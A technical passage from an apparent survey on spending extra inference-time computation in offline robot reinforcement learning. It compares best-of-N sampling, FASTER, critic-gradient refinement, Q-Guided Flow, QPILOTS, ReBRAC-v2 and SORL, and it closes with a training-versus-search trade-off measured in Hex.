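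Performance drops when chunks are too long. In tests of that variant with three cubes, performance improved up to ten actions per chunk, was worse at 25, and fell to zero at 50. With longer chunks, the arm has to wait longer before it can react to anything unexpected, and the policy has to get many more numbers right at once. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the basic recipe, with its critic choosing among N chunks from a flow policy at run time.

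### FASTER: discarding candidates early

Best-of-N takes a lot of compute when each sample takes many steps to generate. If a diffusion policy takes T denoising steps per action, N candidates require T × N passes through the policy and N through the critic. With typical values of T = 10 and N = 8, executing one action takes 88 passes, and the other seven candidates go unused.

Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, train a small network to discard weak candidates before the policy finishes generating them. They treat this as a Markov decision process of its own, which runs within a single decision of the robot:

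- The state consists of the robot's situation, the current denoising step, the set of surviving candidates and their partly denoised actions.
- An action keeps or discards each surviving candidate, and has to keep at least one.
- The policy then applies one denoising step to the survivors. The process ends when only one is left or when denoising is complete.
- The reward is 0 until the end, and then equals the ordinary critic's score for the action that the robot executes.

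A second critic, the denoise critic, can learn to make these choices by temporal-difference learning, just as an ordinary critic learns about the robot's task. In practice, Dong and colleagues found that the program could make the whole choice at the start. The random noise from which an action grows already largely determines how good the action will be, so the denoise critic Q^dn(s,ε) only has to predict the final score from the state s and the noise ε. The program draws N noise samples, keeps the one with the highest prediction, and generates only that action. Training then reduces to ordinary regression:

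$$L = \left(Q^{dn}(s,\epsilon_{i^*}) - Q(s,a_{i^*})\right)^2$$

Here ε_{i*} is the chosen noise and a_{i*} is the action generated from it. Because the program generates only the chosen action, training corrects the denoise critic when it overestimates the value of a noise sample. Training has less opportunity to correct underestimates, since noise samples with underestimated values are rarely chosen.

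This reduces the computation to N passes through the denoise critic and T through the policy, or 18 passes instead of 88 in the example. The reduction is larger when the policy is much bigger than the critic. Dong and colleagues tested this with π0.5, a robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into actions, and a denoise critic with 20 million parameters. Their baseline was EXPO, an online method that samples actions from a diffusion policy, adjusts them with a small second network and executes the one with the highest value.

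| Cost with the large policy | EXPO | EXPO with FASTER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations per action | 37.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 8 times |
| Time per action | 566 ms | 335 ms | 1.7 times |
| Time per training update | 11.6 s | 2.5 s | about 4.5 times |

FASTER reduced the time per action much less than the number of operations, probably because a graphics processor can generate several candidates in parallel. It therefore helps most when computation is scarce or during training, where every update also requires generating candidates.

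On four simulated manipulation tasks, from lifting a block to hanging a tool on a rack, FASTER's success rates were within the margin of error of full best-of-N for both EXPO and IDQL. With π0.5, FASTER matched EXPO on most of five tasks where the original policy had succeeded 40–60% of the time. The abstract listed by ICML for *FASTER* is more favourable, describing a further improvement in success with the large policy.

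Further tests on two of the tasks support the simplification. Discarding candidates at the start worked about as well as discarding them at a later denoising step or learning when to discard them. A denoise critic about a quarter of the size of the ordinary critic was also good enough. However, the method needs a policy that starts from random noise, and it doesn't reduce how much experience the underlying algorithm needs. It also has the same limits as best-of-N, since the chosen action is still one that the policy could have produced, and the denoise critic learns to predict the ordinary critic's scores.

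## How does the gradient of the value function improve an action?

Best-of-N accepts or rejects each action as a whole, which makes it inefficient when actions have many coordinates. The critic's gradient has a separate component for each coordinate, so one step can improve them all. Suppose again that an action's value is the sum of 25 contributions, one per coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient is then 1 in every coordinate. Raising each coordinate by 0.35 adds 8.75 to the value, about as much as choosing the best of 16 samples, and raising each by 1 adds 25. However, the gradient can't be used to detect when the action has become so unlike the data that the gradient itself is unreliable.

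### One step on a finished action

In its simplest form, gradient refinement adds β∇ₐQ(s,a) to the finished action once per time step. Park and colleagues call this on-the-fly policy extraction, or OPEX. A small enough step raises the critic's score wherever the slope isn't zero, but a large one can overshoot. Suppose Q = −(a − 1)², which peaks at a = 1. At a = 0.6 the slope, 2(1 − a), is 0.8. With β = 0.1 the action moves to 0.68, and with β = 0.5 it reaches the peak. With β = 1 it moves to 1.4, as far from the peak as it started, and with a larger β it ends up even farther away.

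The best β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the gradient. Park and colleagues used 0.0003 for the kitchen tasks, 0.3 for the ant mazes, and 1 for walking and running tasks with exploratory data. A β that works on one task may be thousands of times too large for another.

Park and colleagues compared four ways of acting on eight tasks, with eight random seeds each: an IQL policy on its own, best-of-N with 16 samples, OPEX, and test-time training, which keeps updating the policy's weights. OPEX and test-time training beat the other two on many tasks, often by a wide margin. Park and colleagues attribute the gains to better actions in states that training didn't cover. But they had extracted the IQL policies with AWR, the weakest of their three extraction methods, so the policies may have had room to improve in familiar states too. Starting from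 policies already trained with the critic's gradient would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Several steps from several starting points

One gradient step explores only the immediate surroundings of one sample. Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Agnostic RL*, combine gradient refinement with best-of-N:

1. The program samples several actions from the policy and keeps the few that the critic scores highest.
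2. It moves each of these up the critic's gradient several times, keeping a step only if the score rises.
3. It picks one of the refined actions, with probability proportional to exp(Q).

The check in step 2 prevents the kind of overshoot that β = 1 caused in the example. It can't detect an error in the critic, because it uses the same critic to evaluate the action.

Mark and colleagues use this procedure to choose actions as the agent interacts with its environment, and they also train the policy to imitate the refined actions. Their scores therefore reflect both better choices at run time and a better policy. Their ablations still indicate what each stage contributes. In a large ant maze, the agent scored 0 without the sampling stage. Without the gradient steps, it scored 74 before online training and 95 after, almost the same as the full method (73 and 95). On CALVIN, where a simulated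 arm has to complete four tabletop tasks from camera images, removing either stage lowered the return after online training, to 389 without the sampling stage and 357 without the gradient steps.

Mark and colleagues suggest that gradient steps help mainly when the dataset covers a narrow range of actions, as it does on CALVIN. That makes sense, because a policy trained on such data proposes similar actions, so best-of-N has little to choose from.

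The starting points also matter. When Mark and colleagues replaced the procedure with the cross-entropy method and started the search from random actions, performance before online training was at or near 0, because the search found actions whose value the critic greatly overestimated. When they started the search from an imitation policy instead, it still did worse than their procedure on a kitchen task and on CALVIN. They suspect that the cross-entropy method averaged distinct behaviours into an action that no demonstration contains.

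Zhou and colleagues tested repeated refinement only at run time, using a method called GradStep. A flow policy trained only by imitation generated a complete action, and the program then adjusted it with up to five gradient steps. This succeeded 12% of the time on average across 20 OGBench tasks, compared with 53% when the program applied the gradient while the policy was still generating the action. Tuning selected the smallest available step size in all four environments, which suggests that larger steps did more harm than good.

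One plausible reason is that a finished action already follows one way of doing the task. If the policy has produced a push from the left, a small change can't turn it into a push from the right, and a large change may end somewhere in between. A correction early in generation can still affect which side the push comes from, and the remaining steps can then turn the result into a plausible push.

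### The distribution that guidance aims for

Gradient guidance needs a definition of what it should produce, since following the critic alone would ignore the data. The usual objective rewards a high critic score and penalises departure from the reference policy π̂:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β means less guidance, whereas in OPEX a larger β means a bigger step. To solve the problem, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

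$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for Q and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, the same value-weighted target that rejection sampling draws from, with α = 1/β.

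Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient with respect to the action removes Z:

$$\nabla_a \log \pi^* = \nabla_a \log \hat\pi + \frac{\nabla_a Q}{\beta}$$

The first term points towards actions more common under the reference policy, and the second towards actions the critic scores higher. Suppose the reference policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q = −(a − 1)² as before. The two terms cancel at a = 2/(β + 2), which is 0.17 for β = 10, 0.67 for β = 1 and 0.95 for β = 0.1. Repeatedly refining a finished action uses only the second term, so the action would move to 1.

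Image generators use the same idea, called classifier guidance, to steer a picture towards a category. In a flow policy, the learned velocity (the direction and speed of the next step from noise to action) takes the place of the first term, which the policy doesn't compute explicitly. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the critic's gradient to the velocity at every step. *Q-VGM* (2026) states the trade-off directly in terms of velocities. It seeks a correction that raises the score of the finished action, and it penalises departures from the reference velocity.

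### Where to take the gradient

Generation starts with pure noise at t = 0 and ends with a finished action at t = 1. In between, the program has only a noisy action, but the critic has learned from finished ones. Zhou and colleagues compare three ways to handle this mismatch.

Computing the gradient at the noisy action itself, as a 2025 method called QFQL does, takes the least computation. The critic may be wrong there because the input is unlike its training data, but the gradient can give the wrong correction even when Q is known exactly. Suppose that at t = 0.5 the noisy action is 0.5 and its velocity is 1, so it is heading for 1.0, the peak of Q = −(a − 1)². The slope of Q at 0.5 is 1, so guidance pushes the action past the peak, although it needed no correction. In a one-dimensional example with three clusters of actions, Zhou and colleagues found that this gradient led to the wrong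 final action at every guidance weight they tried.

Training a critic on noisy actions prevents the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Zhou and colleagues also tried this with RobustQ, which learns to predict a finished action's value from a noisy copy. Early in generation, however, the noisy copy contains little information about the finished action.

A more principled choice is to define the value of a noisy action as the value of the finished action it would become. The program must then run all the remaining flow steps and differentiate back through them, which is called backpropagation through time (BPTT). With ten flow steps, the first gradient passes through the policy network up to ten times, multiplying many slopes together as in planning by backpropagation. In the one-dimensional examples, the result could become highly unstable at larger guidance weights.

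The third option estimates the finished action in one step, by following the current velocity in a straight line for the rest of the way:

$$\hat a_1 = a_t + (1-t)\,v(s,a_t,t)$$

The critic then evaluates something close to a finished action, and no gradient has to pass through the chain. The estimate is crude at the start. For a perfectly trained flow policy at t = 0, it is the average of all the actions the policy might take. The estimate improves as generation proceeds, and before the last step it equals the action the policy would output without further guidance.

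### Q-Guided Flow line by line

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), uses the third option. It needs a flow policy trained to imitate and a separately trained critic, both frozen. With ten flow steps, it generates an action as follows:

1. Draw a random starting point a from a normal distribution and set t = 0.
2. Ask the policy network for the velocity v at the current a and t.
3. Estimate the finished action as â = a + (1 − t)v.
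4. Compute g, the gradient of the critic at â.
5. Move to a + 0.1(v + wg), where w = 1/β is the guidance weight, and add 0.1 to t.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until t = 1, then execute the action.

Suppose that at t = 0.5 the noisy action is 0.2 and the velocity is 0.8. The estimated final action is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If Q = −(a − 1)², its gradient at 0.6 is 0.8. With a guidance weight of 0.5, a step of size 0.1 moves the action to 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.32, instead of 0.28 without guidance.

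The policy network then computes a new velocity from 0.32. If the velocity stayed at 0.8, the next estimate would be 0.64 and the gradient would shrink to 0.72. Continuing to t = 1 would give a final action of 0.76, compared with 0.60 without guidance. In practice the velocity also changes, and a good policy moves the action back if guidance has pushed it away from the actions in the data.

Computing the gradient adds one forward and one backward pass through the critic to each flow step. Zhou and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation if the critic is large.

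### Why dropping the Jacobian helped

Step 4 contains a shortcut. Changing the noisy action slightly also changes the velocity, and therefore the estimate â. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the noisy action is

$$\nabla_{a_t} Q(s,\hat a_1) = J^\top\,\nabla_{\hat a_1} Q(s,\hat a_1), \qquad J = I + (1-t)\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial a_t}$$

QGF replaces the matrix J, called the Jacobian, with the identity matrix I, as if the velocity stayed the same. This reduces computation because it avoids differentiating the policy network. Zhou and colleagues found that it also improved the method.

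In the worked example, J can make the correction too large and too sensitive to the noisy action. If the velocity falls by as much as the action rises, then J = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the gradient halves to 0.4. Near a point where the policy switches from one side of the cube to the other, the velocity might rise ten times as fast as the action. Then J = 6 and the gradient is 4.8, so with a weight of 0.5 the correction is three times as large as the policy's own velocity. A slightly different noisy action would receive a completely different correction.

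Zhou and colleagues measured the gradient's sensitivity by adding a little noise to the noisy action and comparing the gradient's direction before and after. Averaged over 20 tasks, QGF's gradient changed direction least, and including the Jacobian made it more sensitive. The critic also scored QGF's finished actions higher than those from the version with the Jacobian, and close to those from best-of-N. Only using the gradient at the noisy action gave higher scores, and it did so by exploiting errors in the critic.

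Several variants suggest that the problem is the size of J more than its direction. One kept J's rotation but removed its stretching and shrinking, and another used the identity plus a tenth of J. Both performed about as well as QGF. Averaging J over several slightly perturbed actions didn't restore the lost performance.

Leaving out the Jacobian J also loses information. For a perfectly trained flow policy, J is small in directions where the data barely varies, so including it would shrink gradient steps that move the action away from the data. A preliminary test on Puzzle-4x4 suggests that this information can be useful. When the agent continued to learn online, QGF improved much faster, but the version with the Jacobian eventually matched or slightly exceeded it. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the Jacobian makes the gradient noisier but less biased.

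The one-step estimate saves computation, and it also worked better than two alternatives. Running the full generation process to get the finished action, while still dropping the Jacobian, gave noisier gradients and lower success, as did using a network trained to predict the end of the process. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the full process always ends at an action typical of the data, while the cruder one-step estimate lets guidance shift the result more freely between different kinds of action.

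### Results against other gradient methods

The main comparison covers four OGBench environments with five tasks each, using datasets of 100 million recorded steps and ten random seeds. Every method uses the same IQL critic and generates chunks of five actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Where the method takes the gradient | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle-4x4 | Scene | Average |
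|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished action (GradStep) | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 11.8 |
| Noisy action (QFQL) | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Noisy action, with a critic trained for it (RobustQ) | 37.1 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 85.9 | 42.3 |
| Through the whole chain (BPTT) | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| One-step estimate, with Jacobian | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
| One-step estimate, no Jacobian (QGF) | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |

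QGF has the best average, but its lead varies between environments. Dropping the Jacobian clearly helped only on Puzzle-4x4, where it added 14.5 points. On the other three environments, the confidence intervals of the two versions overlap, and the version with the Jacobian scored slightly higher on two. With four cubes, every method failed on most tasks. On Scene, a method that doesn't use the critic's gradient did best, with 97.0%. It trains a second flow policy on the better-than-average actions and, at run time, exaggerates the difference between the two policies' velocities.

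Zhou and colleagues then tested harder tasks, in which the agent has to reach any of several specified goals. They compared four guidance methods (QGF with and without the Jacobian, BPTT and QFQL) in five environments. On the easiest, a puzzle with 20 buttons, QGF did worse than QFQL, which takes the gradient at the noisy action. On the other four, which included a larger puzzle and rearranging up to eight cubes, QGF did best. They conclude that their estimator works well on long, hard tasks. But the easiest environment also had less data, with 3 million recorded steps compared with between 100 million and a billion for the others, so difficulty may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

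The guidance weight needs tuning for each environment. Raising it greatly improved success in most of them, until it became large enough to push actions away from the data. QGF did about as well when its reference policy was trained on a quarter of the data, but training the critic on a quarter of the data lowered success on some tasks.

### QPILOTS: one estimate or several

The one-step estimate replaces all the actions that might result from a noisy action with a single one. *QPILOTS* (2026), from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and LG Electronics, starts from a fuller description. If the generation process includes some randomness, the same noisy action can lead to several finished ones. The exact correction then follows the gradient of

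$$V_t(a_t) = \log\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\big(\tau\,Q(s,a_1)\big)\,\middle|\,a_t\right]$$

where the average runs over the finished actions a₁ that could result from a_t, and τ plays the role of 1/β. Good outcomes count for more than bad ones because of the exponential.

Suppose a noisy action is equally likely to become a push on the cube from the left (a = −1, with a value of 0.9) or from the right (a = 1, with a value of 0.5). The action halfway between them (a = 0) misses the cube and has a value of 0.1. The two versions of the method handle this case differently.

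QPILOTS-U uses the same one-step estimate as QGF. The estimate approximates the average finished action, which here is 0, so the critic evaluates a miss that the policy would never choose. The slope at that point may have little to do with either real push. QPILOTS-U is therefore biased because it treats the average outcome as the only one. The estimate can also be wrong because it equals the true average only if the policy has learned its velocities perfectly. However, this version needs no training beyond that of the policy and the critic.

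QPILOTS-M trains an additional network, called a meta flow map, that takes a noisy action and fresh random noise and produces one possible finished action in a single pass. QPILOTS-M draws several of these finished actions (eight in the OGBench tests), scores them all and differentiates the logarithm of the average of their exponentiated scores. In the example, with τ = 1, the push from the left gets 60% of the weight and the push from the right gets 40%.

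This gradient is biased because the map is learned and the program draws only eight samples. It would be exact with a perfect map and unlimited samples. Drawing more samples reduces the bias from sampling, but not the bias from errors in the map. For an idealised version with K flow steps and N samples per step, *QPILOTS* proves that the divergence from the target distribution is at most C(1/K + 1/N). However, the constant C may grow exponentially with the number of action coordinates, which would weaken the guarantee.

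The practical algorithm also differs from the theory in how strongly it applies the gradient. The exact correction multiplies the gradient of V_t by (1 − t)/t, which is 9 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and 0.11 at t = 0.9, and grows without limit as t approaches 0. QGF avoids this by using a constant weight. Both versions of QPILOTS skip the first step, then rescale the gradient to match the length of the policy's velocity and multiply it by a coefficient α.

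With α = 0.3, the correction in the earlier worked step would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, however steep the critic is. This may explain why QPILOTS-U can keep the Jacobian that QGF discards, since even a very large Jacobian can't make the correction very large. The drawback is that the correction doesn't shrink near the critic's peak. If the estimated final action were 0.99, QGF's correction would shrink to 0.01, but QPILOTS-U's would still be 0.24. *Guided Action Flow* (2026), which uses a compact robot policy called SmolVLA, limits large gradients but leaves small ones unchanged. It takes the critic's gradient at the one-step estimate and shortens it only when its length exceeds 1.

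### Fifty tasks with online learning

The largest test of QPILOTS covers 50 OGBench tasks, 20 of them navigation and 30 manipulation. Each agent trained for a million steps on a fixed dataset, then for another 500,000 steps while interacting with the environment. The table shows average success rates in percent before and after the interaction.

| Method | How it uses the critic | Before | After |
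|---|---|---|---|
| IFQL | Chooses the best of 32 samples | 34 | 49 |
| CGQL | Guides generation with a critic for noisy actions | 30 | 67 |
| FEdit | Trains a second network to edit finished actions | 33 | 79 |
| QAM-EDIT | Trains the flow policy with the critic's gradient, plus an editing network | 46 | 85 |
| QPILOTS-U | Guides generation with one estimate | 44 | 89 |
| QPILOTS-M | Guides generation with several samples | 48 | 90 |

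QPILOTS-M's 90% average is the best in the comparison, but it doesn't measure what guidance adds to a frozen policy. Both the critic and the flow policy kept learning during the interaction. The policy imitated the new data as well as the old, and because the new data came from guided actions, part of the benefit of guidance ended up in the policy's weights. Before the interaction, QPILOTS-M averaged 48%, only two points more than QAM-EDIT. The other methods' scores come from an earlier paper rather than new runs.

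QPILOTS-M led the other version by four points when the agent had only the fixed dataset, but the two were almost equal after the interaction. *QPILOTS* suggests that an accurate picture of the possible outcomes matters more when the data covers fewer actions. The largest gain over earlier methods was about 25 points, on a task where a simulated humanoid has to walk through a large maze.

The best α was between 0.2 and 0.5 in nine of the ten environments. In Puzzle-4x4, success was close to flat for α below 1 and rose only at 2.0, the highest value tested. At that setting, the correction is twice as long as the reference policy's velocity, so the critic influences each step more than the policy does.

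### Steering a frozen robot model

A second experiment kept the policy's weights fixed and trained only the critic, over 500,000 steps of interaction on each task. The policy was π0.5, the large robot policy from the FASTER tests, in a version trained on part of LIBERO, a suite of simulated household tasks. The six test tasks were ones that this model completed between 5% and 50% of the time. The critic was trained with SARSA targets, which reuse the recorded next action, because sampling new actions from the three-billion-parameter model at every update would have been too slow.

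The table compares both versions with π0.5 alone, best-of-5 and DSRL, which trains a small policy to choose the large policy's starting noise. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | π0.5 alone | Best-of-5 | DSRL | QPILOTS-U | QPILOTS-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle into bottom drawer | 6 | 10 | 36 | 43 | 41 |
| Bowl onto cabinet | 14 | 19 | 22 | 55 | 42 |
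| Moka pot onto stove | 32 | 53 | 70 | 91 | 78 |
| Tomato sauce into tray | 19 | 35 | 93 | 82 | 87 |
| Bowl into tray | 50 | 66 | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| Two stacked bowls into tray | 36 | 57 | 34 | 89 | 86 |
| Average | 26 | 40 | 58 | 76 | 72 |

QPILOTS-U nearly tripled the average success of the frozen model and had the highest score on five of the six tasks. Its lead over DSRL on the wine bottle and single bowl tasks was within the margin of error. Best-of-5 used the same kind of critic, so its lower scores suggest the gradient found actions the model rarely proposed. Each method had one setting tuned separately for each task, which favours all of them somewhat.

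The more elaborate version did slightly worse here, probably because of its additional network. The meta flow map should learn from the same data as the policy it describes, but most of π0.5's training data isn't public. *QPILOTS* instead trained the map on public demonstrations that only partly overlap with that data. The training took about two days on one H100 graphics processor.

QPILOTS-M was also much slower. Choosing an action took 112.7 milliseconds with π0.5 alone, 114.1 with QPILOTS-U and 240.1 with QPILOTS-M. QPILOTS-U, the simpler version, presumably adds so little time because most of π0.5's time goes to processing the images and the instruction, which happens once per action.

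Later methods try to avoid computing a gradient at run time. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) trains a network to output the correction directly, so each flow step needs one forward pass through that network and no backward pass through a critic. *VaLoP* (2026) has a fast version for robots that predicts the direction and length of the correction separately. Its network has fewer than a million parameters and takes 1.6 to 2.9 hours per task to train on one graphics processor. The length still comes from QGF, because *VaLoP* scales its corrections during training to match the size of QGF's gradient.

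## Which use of extra computation gains most?

The answer depends on how one measures the extra computation. The simplest measure is the number of network evaluations. TD-MPC2, for example, evaluates its world model 9,216 times per action. This measure ignores network size, and one pass through a robot policy with three billion parameters takes far more arithmetic than one pass through a small critic. Counting the total arithmetic corrects for size. A robot also has to wait for the result before it can act, and that delay often matters more than either count.

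Delay is not proportional to arithmetic because a graphics processor can do many calculations at once. Generating 16 actions in parallel takes 16 times the arithmetic of generating one but may take hardly any longer, while 16 steps that each depend on the previous one take 16 times as long as one step. This is why Dream-MPC, with only 15 model evaluations per action, was barely faster than a planner that used thousands, and why FASTER cut the arithmetic eightfold but the time by less than half.

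Drawing samples in parallel still adds some delay. In *ELASTIC*, Li, Swamy and colleagues (2026) note that a robot's onboard computer has limited parallelism and memory bandwidth. They cite *RoboMonkey* (2025), a system that samples and checks actions from large robot policies. With 16 samples, *RoboMonkey* took more than four times as long as the policy alone, even with software built to serve many samples quickly.

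The answer also depends on whether computation is measured per action, per second or per attempt. A policy that produces action chunks can use extra computation to generate each chunk in more steps, or to generate new chunks more often. *Refinement vs. Replanning* (2026) compares these options for one frozen robot policy and records task success alongside the computation used per second and per complete attempt. Using more computation to choose each action can reduce the total for the attempt if the robot then finishes in fewer moves.

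### Sampling and refinement in the same agent

*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) tested sampling and refinement together, which makes the two easy to compare. Its policy is a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into an action in a single pass. The policy learned by following the critic's gradient while imitating the data. At run time, the agent draws K actions, moves each one J steps along the critic's gradient, and executes the action with the highest score. Each step has length 0.01, however steep the gradient is. The agent has four critics and uses the lowest of their scores.

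The table shows average scores on six OGBench tasks. The two marked "about" come from the percentage gains that Tarasov and Katzschmann report.

| Samples (K) | Gradient steps (J) | Average score | Gain over one plain sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55.1 | – |
| 1 | 4 | about 59.3 | 7.6% |
| 8 | 0 | about 62.9 | 14.1% |
| 32 | 2 | 63.9 | 16% |
| 32 | 1 | 64.4 | 17% |

Eight samples without refinement achieved about five-sixths of the largest gain. The difference between the last two rows is too small to be meaningful with only two to four training seeds per task.

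Sampling also added less delay than the gradient steps. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, choosing an action took 1.11 milliseconds with one sample, 1.21 with the best of 32, and 1.59 with the best of 32 after two gradient steps. The 31 extra samples added about 0.1 milliseconds and the two gradient steps nearly 0.4. These times cover only computation on the card, not data transfer to or from it.

AntSoccer, where a four-legged robot has to move a ball to a target, is an exception to the pattern in the averages. With 32 samples, adding one or two gradient steps raised the score from 42.5 to 54.5.

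Tarasov and Katzschmann then applied the same procedure to three other recent offline agents, with up to 64 samples and four gradient steps.

| Agent | One plain sample | Best setting | Worst setting | Best K and J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 32.1 | 33.3 | 15.2 | 1 and 4 |
| GFP | 50.6 | 53.5 | 28.0 | 1 and 1 |
| DriftQL | 34.7 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 2 and 1 |
| ReBRAC-v2 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 54.7 | 32 and 1 |

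The three agents gained between 1.3 and 3.0 points at best, and their scores fell substantially with 32 or 64 samples, so more sampling is not a safe default. Every agent used gradient steps of the same length, and the others might have done somewhat better with a length chosen for each of them.

Adding this procedure to an existing agent will probably gain less than the 9.3 points it gained here, partly because of how ReBRAC-v2 was designed. Tarasov and Katzschmann first settled on 32 samples and two gradient steps, then searched about 600 configurations for the rest of the design on these same six tasks. That search favoured policies and critics that work well with many samples, an advantage the other three agents did not have.

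### Gradient guidance against best-of-N

Using the gradient to refine a finished action works less well than applying it during generation, as QGF does. Zhou and colleagues also compared QGF with best-of-N on the 20 OGBench tasks of their main experiment. QGF did better than best-of-4, while best-of-16 matched QGF or did slightly better. Generating four actions with QGF and keeping the best one improved on QGF alone and matched best-of-16.

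Zhou and colleagues describe best-of-N as orders of magnitude more expensive than QGF in arithmetic. A simple count of network passes gives a much smaller difference. Let p be the arithmetic for one pass through the policy, c the arithmetic for scoring one action, and T the number of flow steps. Computing the critic's gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, or roughly 2c. The cost of one action is then

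$$C_{\text{best-of-}N} = N(Tp + c), \qquad C_{\text{QGF}} = T(p + 2c)$$

Best-of-N always takes less than N times as much computation as QGF, so best-of-4 takes less than four times as much. In these experiments, T was 10 and the two critics had hidden layers the same size as the policy's, so c is about 2p. The table uses these values and measures computation in policy passes.

| Method | Total arithmetic | Passes in sequence | Success |
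|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 48 | 11 | Below QGF |
| QGF | 50 | 30 | 52.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 192 | 11 | Level with QGF or slightly higher |
| Best of 4 from QGF | 208 | 31 | Level with best-of-16 |

By this count, QGF makes better use of a small compute budget, since it beats best-of-4 with about the same amount of arithmetic. Combining the two methods reduces the number of samples from 16 to four but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. If the hardware can generate 16 samples in parallel, best-of-16 should also be faster than QGF, because fewer of its passes have to run one after another.

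The comparison changes when the policy is much larger than the critic, because the critic's share of the arithmetic is then negligible. QGF takes about as much arithmetic as one ordinary action, while best-of-16 takes 16 times as much. With π0.5, for example, guidance based on a one-step estimate added about 1% to the time per action.

### More steps to generate each action

A flow policy can also generate each action in more steps, which doesn't involve the critic. Ordinary flow policies produce poor actions if they take only one or two large steps. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore use a shortcut policy in their method, SORL. The network receives the step size as an input and learns to make one large step end where two steps of half the size would. The same policy can then generate an action in one, two, four or eight steps.

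With training held fixed, more inference steps generally improved performance. *Scaling Offline Reinforcement Learning at Test Time* (Espinosa-Dice, 2025) illustrates this on OGBench's Scene task, where the arm pushes at a handle with one step but grips it with eight. The extra steps follow the learned policy more accurately, so they can't correct a policy that has learned the wrong behaviour. Adding steps also stopped being worthwhile fairly early. For their main results, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used four steps in seven of the eight environments and two in the other, although they had trained the policy with up to eight.

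Another experiment tested whether extra computation at run time can make up for less computation in training. Training SORL's policy against the critic means backpropagating the critic's gradient through the generation steps, so each extra step slows training. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues reduced the maximum number of steps in training from eight to four, two or one. On Scene, they then recovered the fully trained policy's performance by generating actions in more steps than this training had used and choosing the best of eight samples.

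According to Espinosa-Dice, performance dropped sharply when the policy used more steps than it had optimised in training, unless best-of-8 selected among the results. The benefit levelled off when training used about four steps. In a separate test across several environments, training with more than four steps also brought little further improvement.

Whether to add steps or samples can depend on the stage of the task. Suppose a robot has to pick up the purple mug, but its policy sometimes reaches for the blue one. More steps make the reach for the blue mug more precise, while a second sample may go for the purple one. Once the gripper is near the right handle, precision matters more, so extra steps become more useful.

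ELASTIC learns this allocation by reinforcement learning. While a frozen policy is generating several candidate actions, a second policy decides how large a step each candidate takes and which candidates to drop. Its reward is

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha L - \beta(P-1)$$

where L is the number of steps taken by the slowest candidate, P is the average number of candidates still in progress, and α and β set the price of each. With a high α, the second policy learns to save steps, and with a high β it learns to save samples. In simulated manipulation tasks, it did better than fixed allocations with the same average cost, including ones that spent everything on steps. On a real robot controlled by π0.5, it matched the success of best-of-10 with 34% less delay.

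### An exchange rate between training and search

The clearest measurement of the trade-off between run-time computation and training comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play it. During training, the agents used a tree search of 64 nodes for every move, where each node is one position the network evaluates. Jones then took agents saved at different stages of training on a 9×9 board and let them search between 1 and 512 nodes.

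Each agent's playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, eventually levelling off. Jones compared equally strong agents and found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search, down to a minimum of one node. For example, an agent that needed 64 nodes to reach a given strength would need about four after ten times as much training.

This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less computation than training because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. But search has to be repeated at every move, whereas training is done once.

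A rough calculation shows how many moves it takes for extra training to reduce total computation. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits a new curve to some of Jones's data, estimates that a node takes about 4.12 million arithmetic operations for one of the smaller networks. Suppose that training took 10¹⁵ operations. Ten times as much training takes another 9 × 10¹⁵ and saves about 60 nodes, or 250 million operations, per move. The savings therefore exceed the extra training computation after about 36 million moves, which take three weeks at 20 decisions a second.

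The trade-off between training and search compute may be different for robots. Hex has exact rules, so a larger search doesn't accumulate prediction errors, and perfect play sets a known limit on performance. Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. He notes that the odds are the same in a game where each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number wins, which is equivalent to best-of-N with a perfect ranker.

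### Where the curves flatten in control

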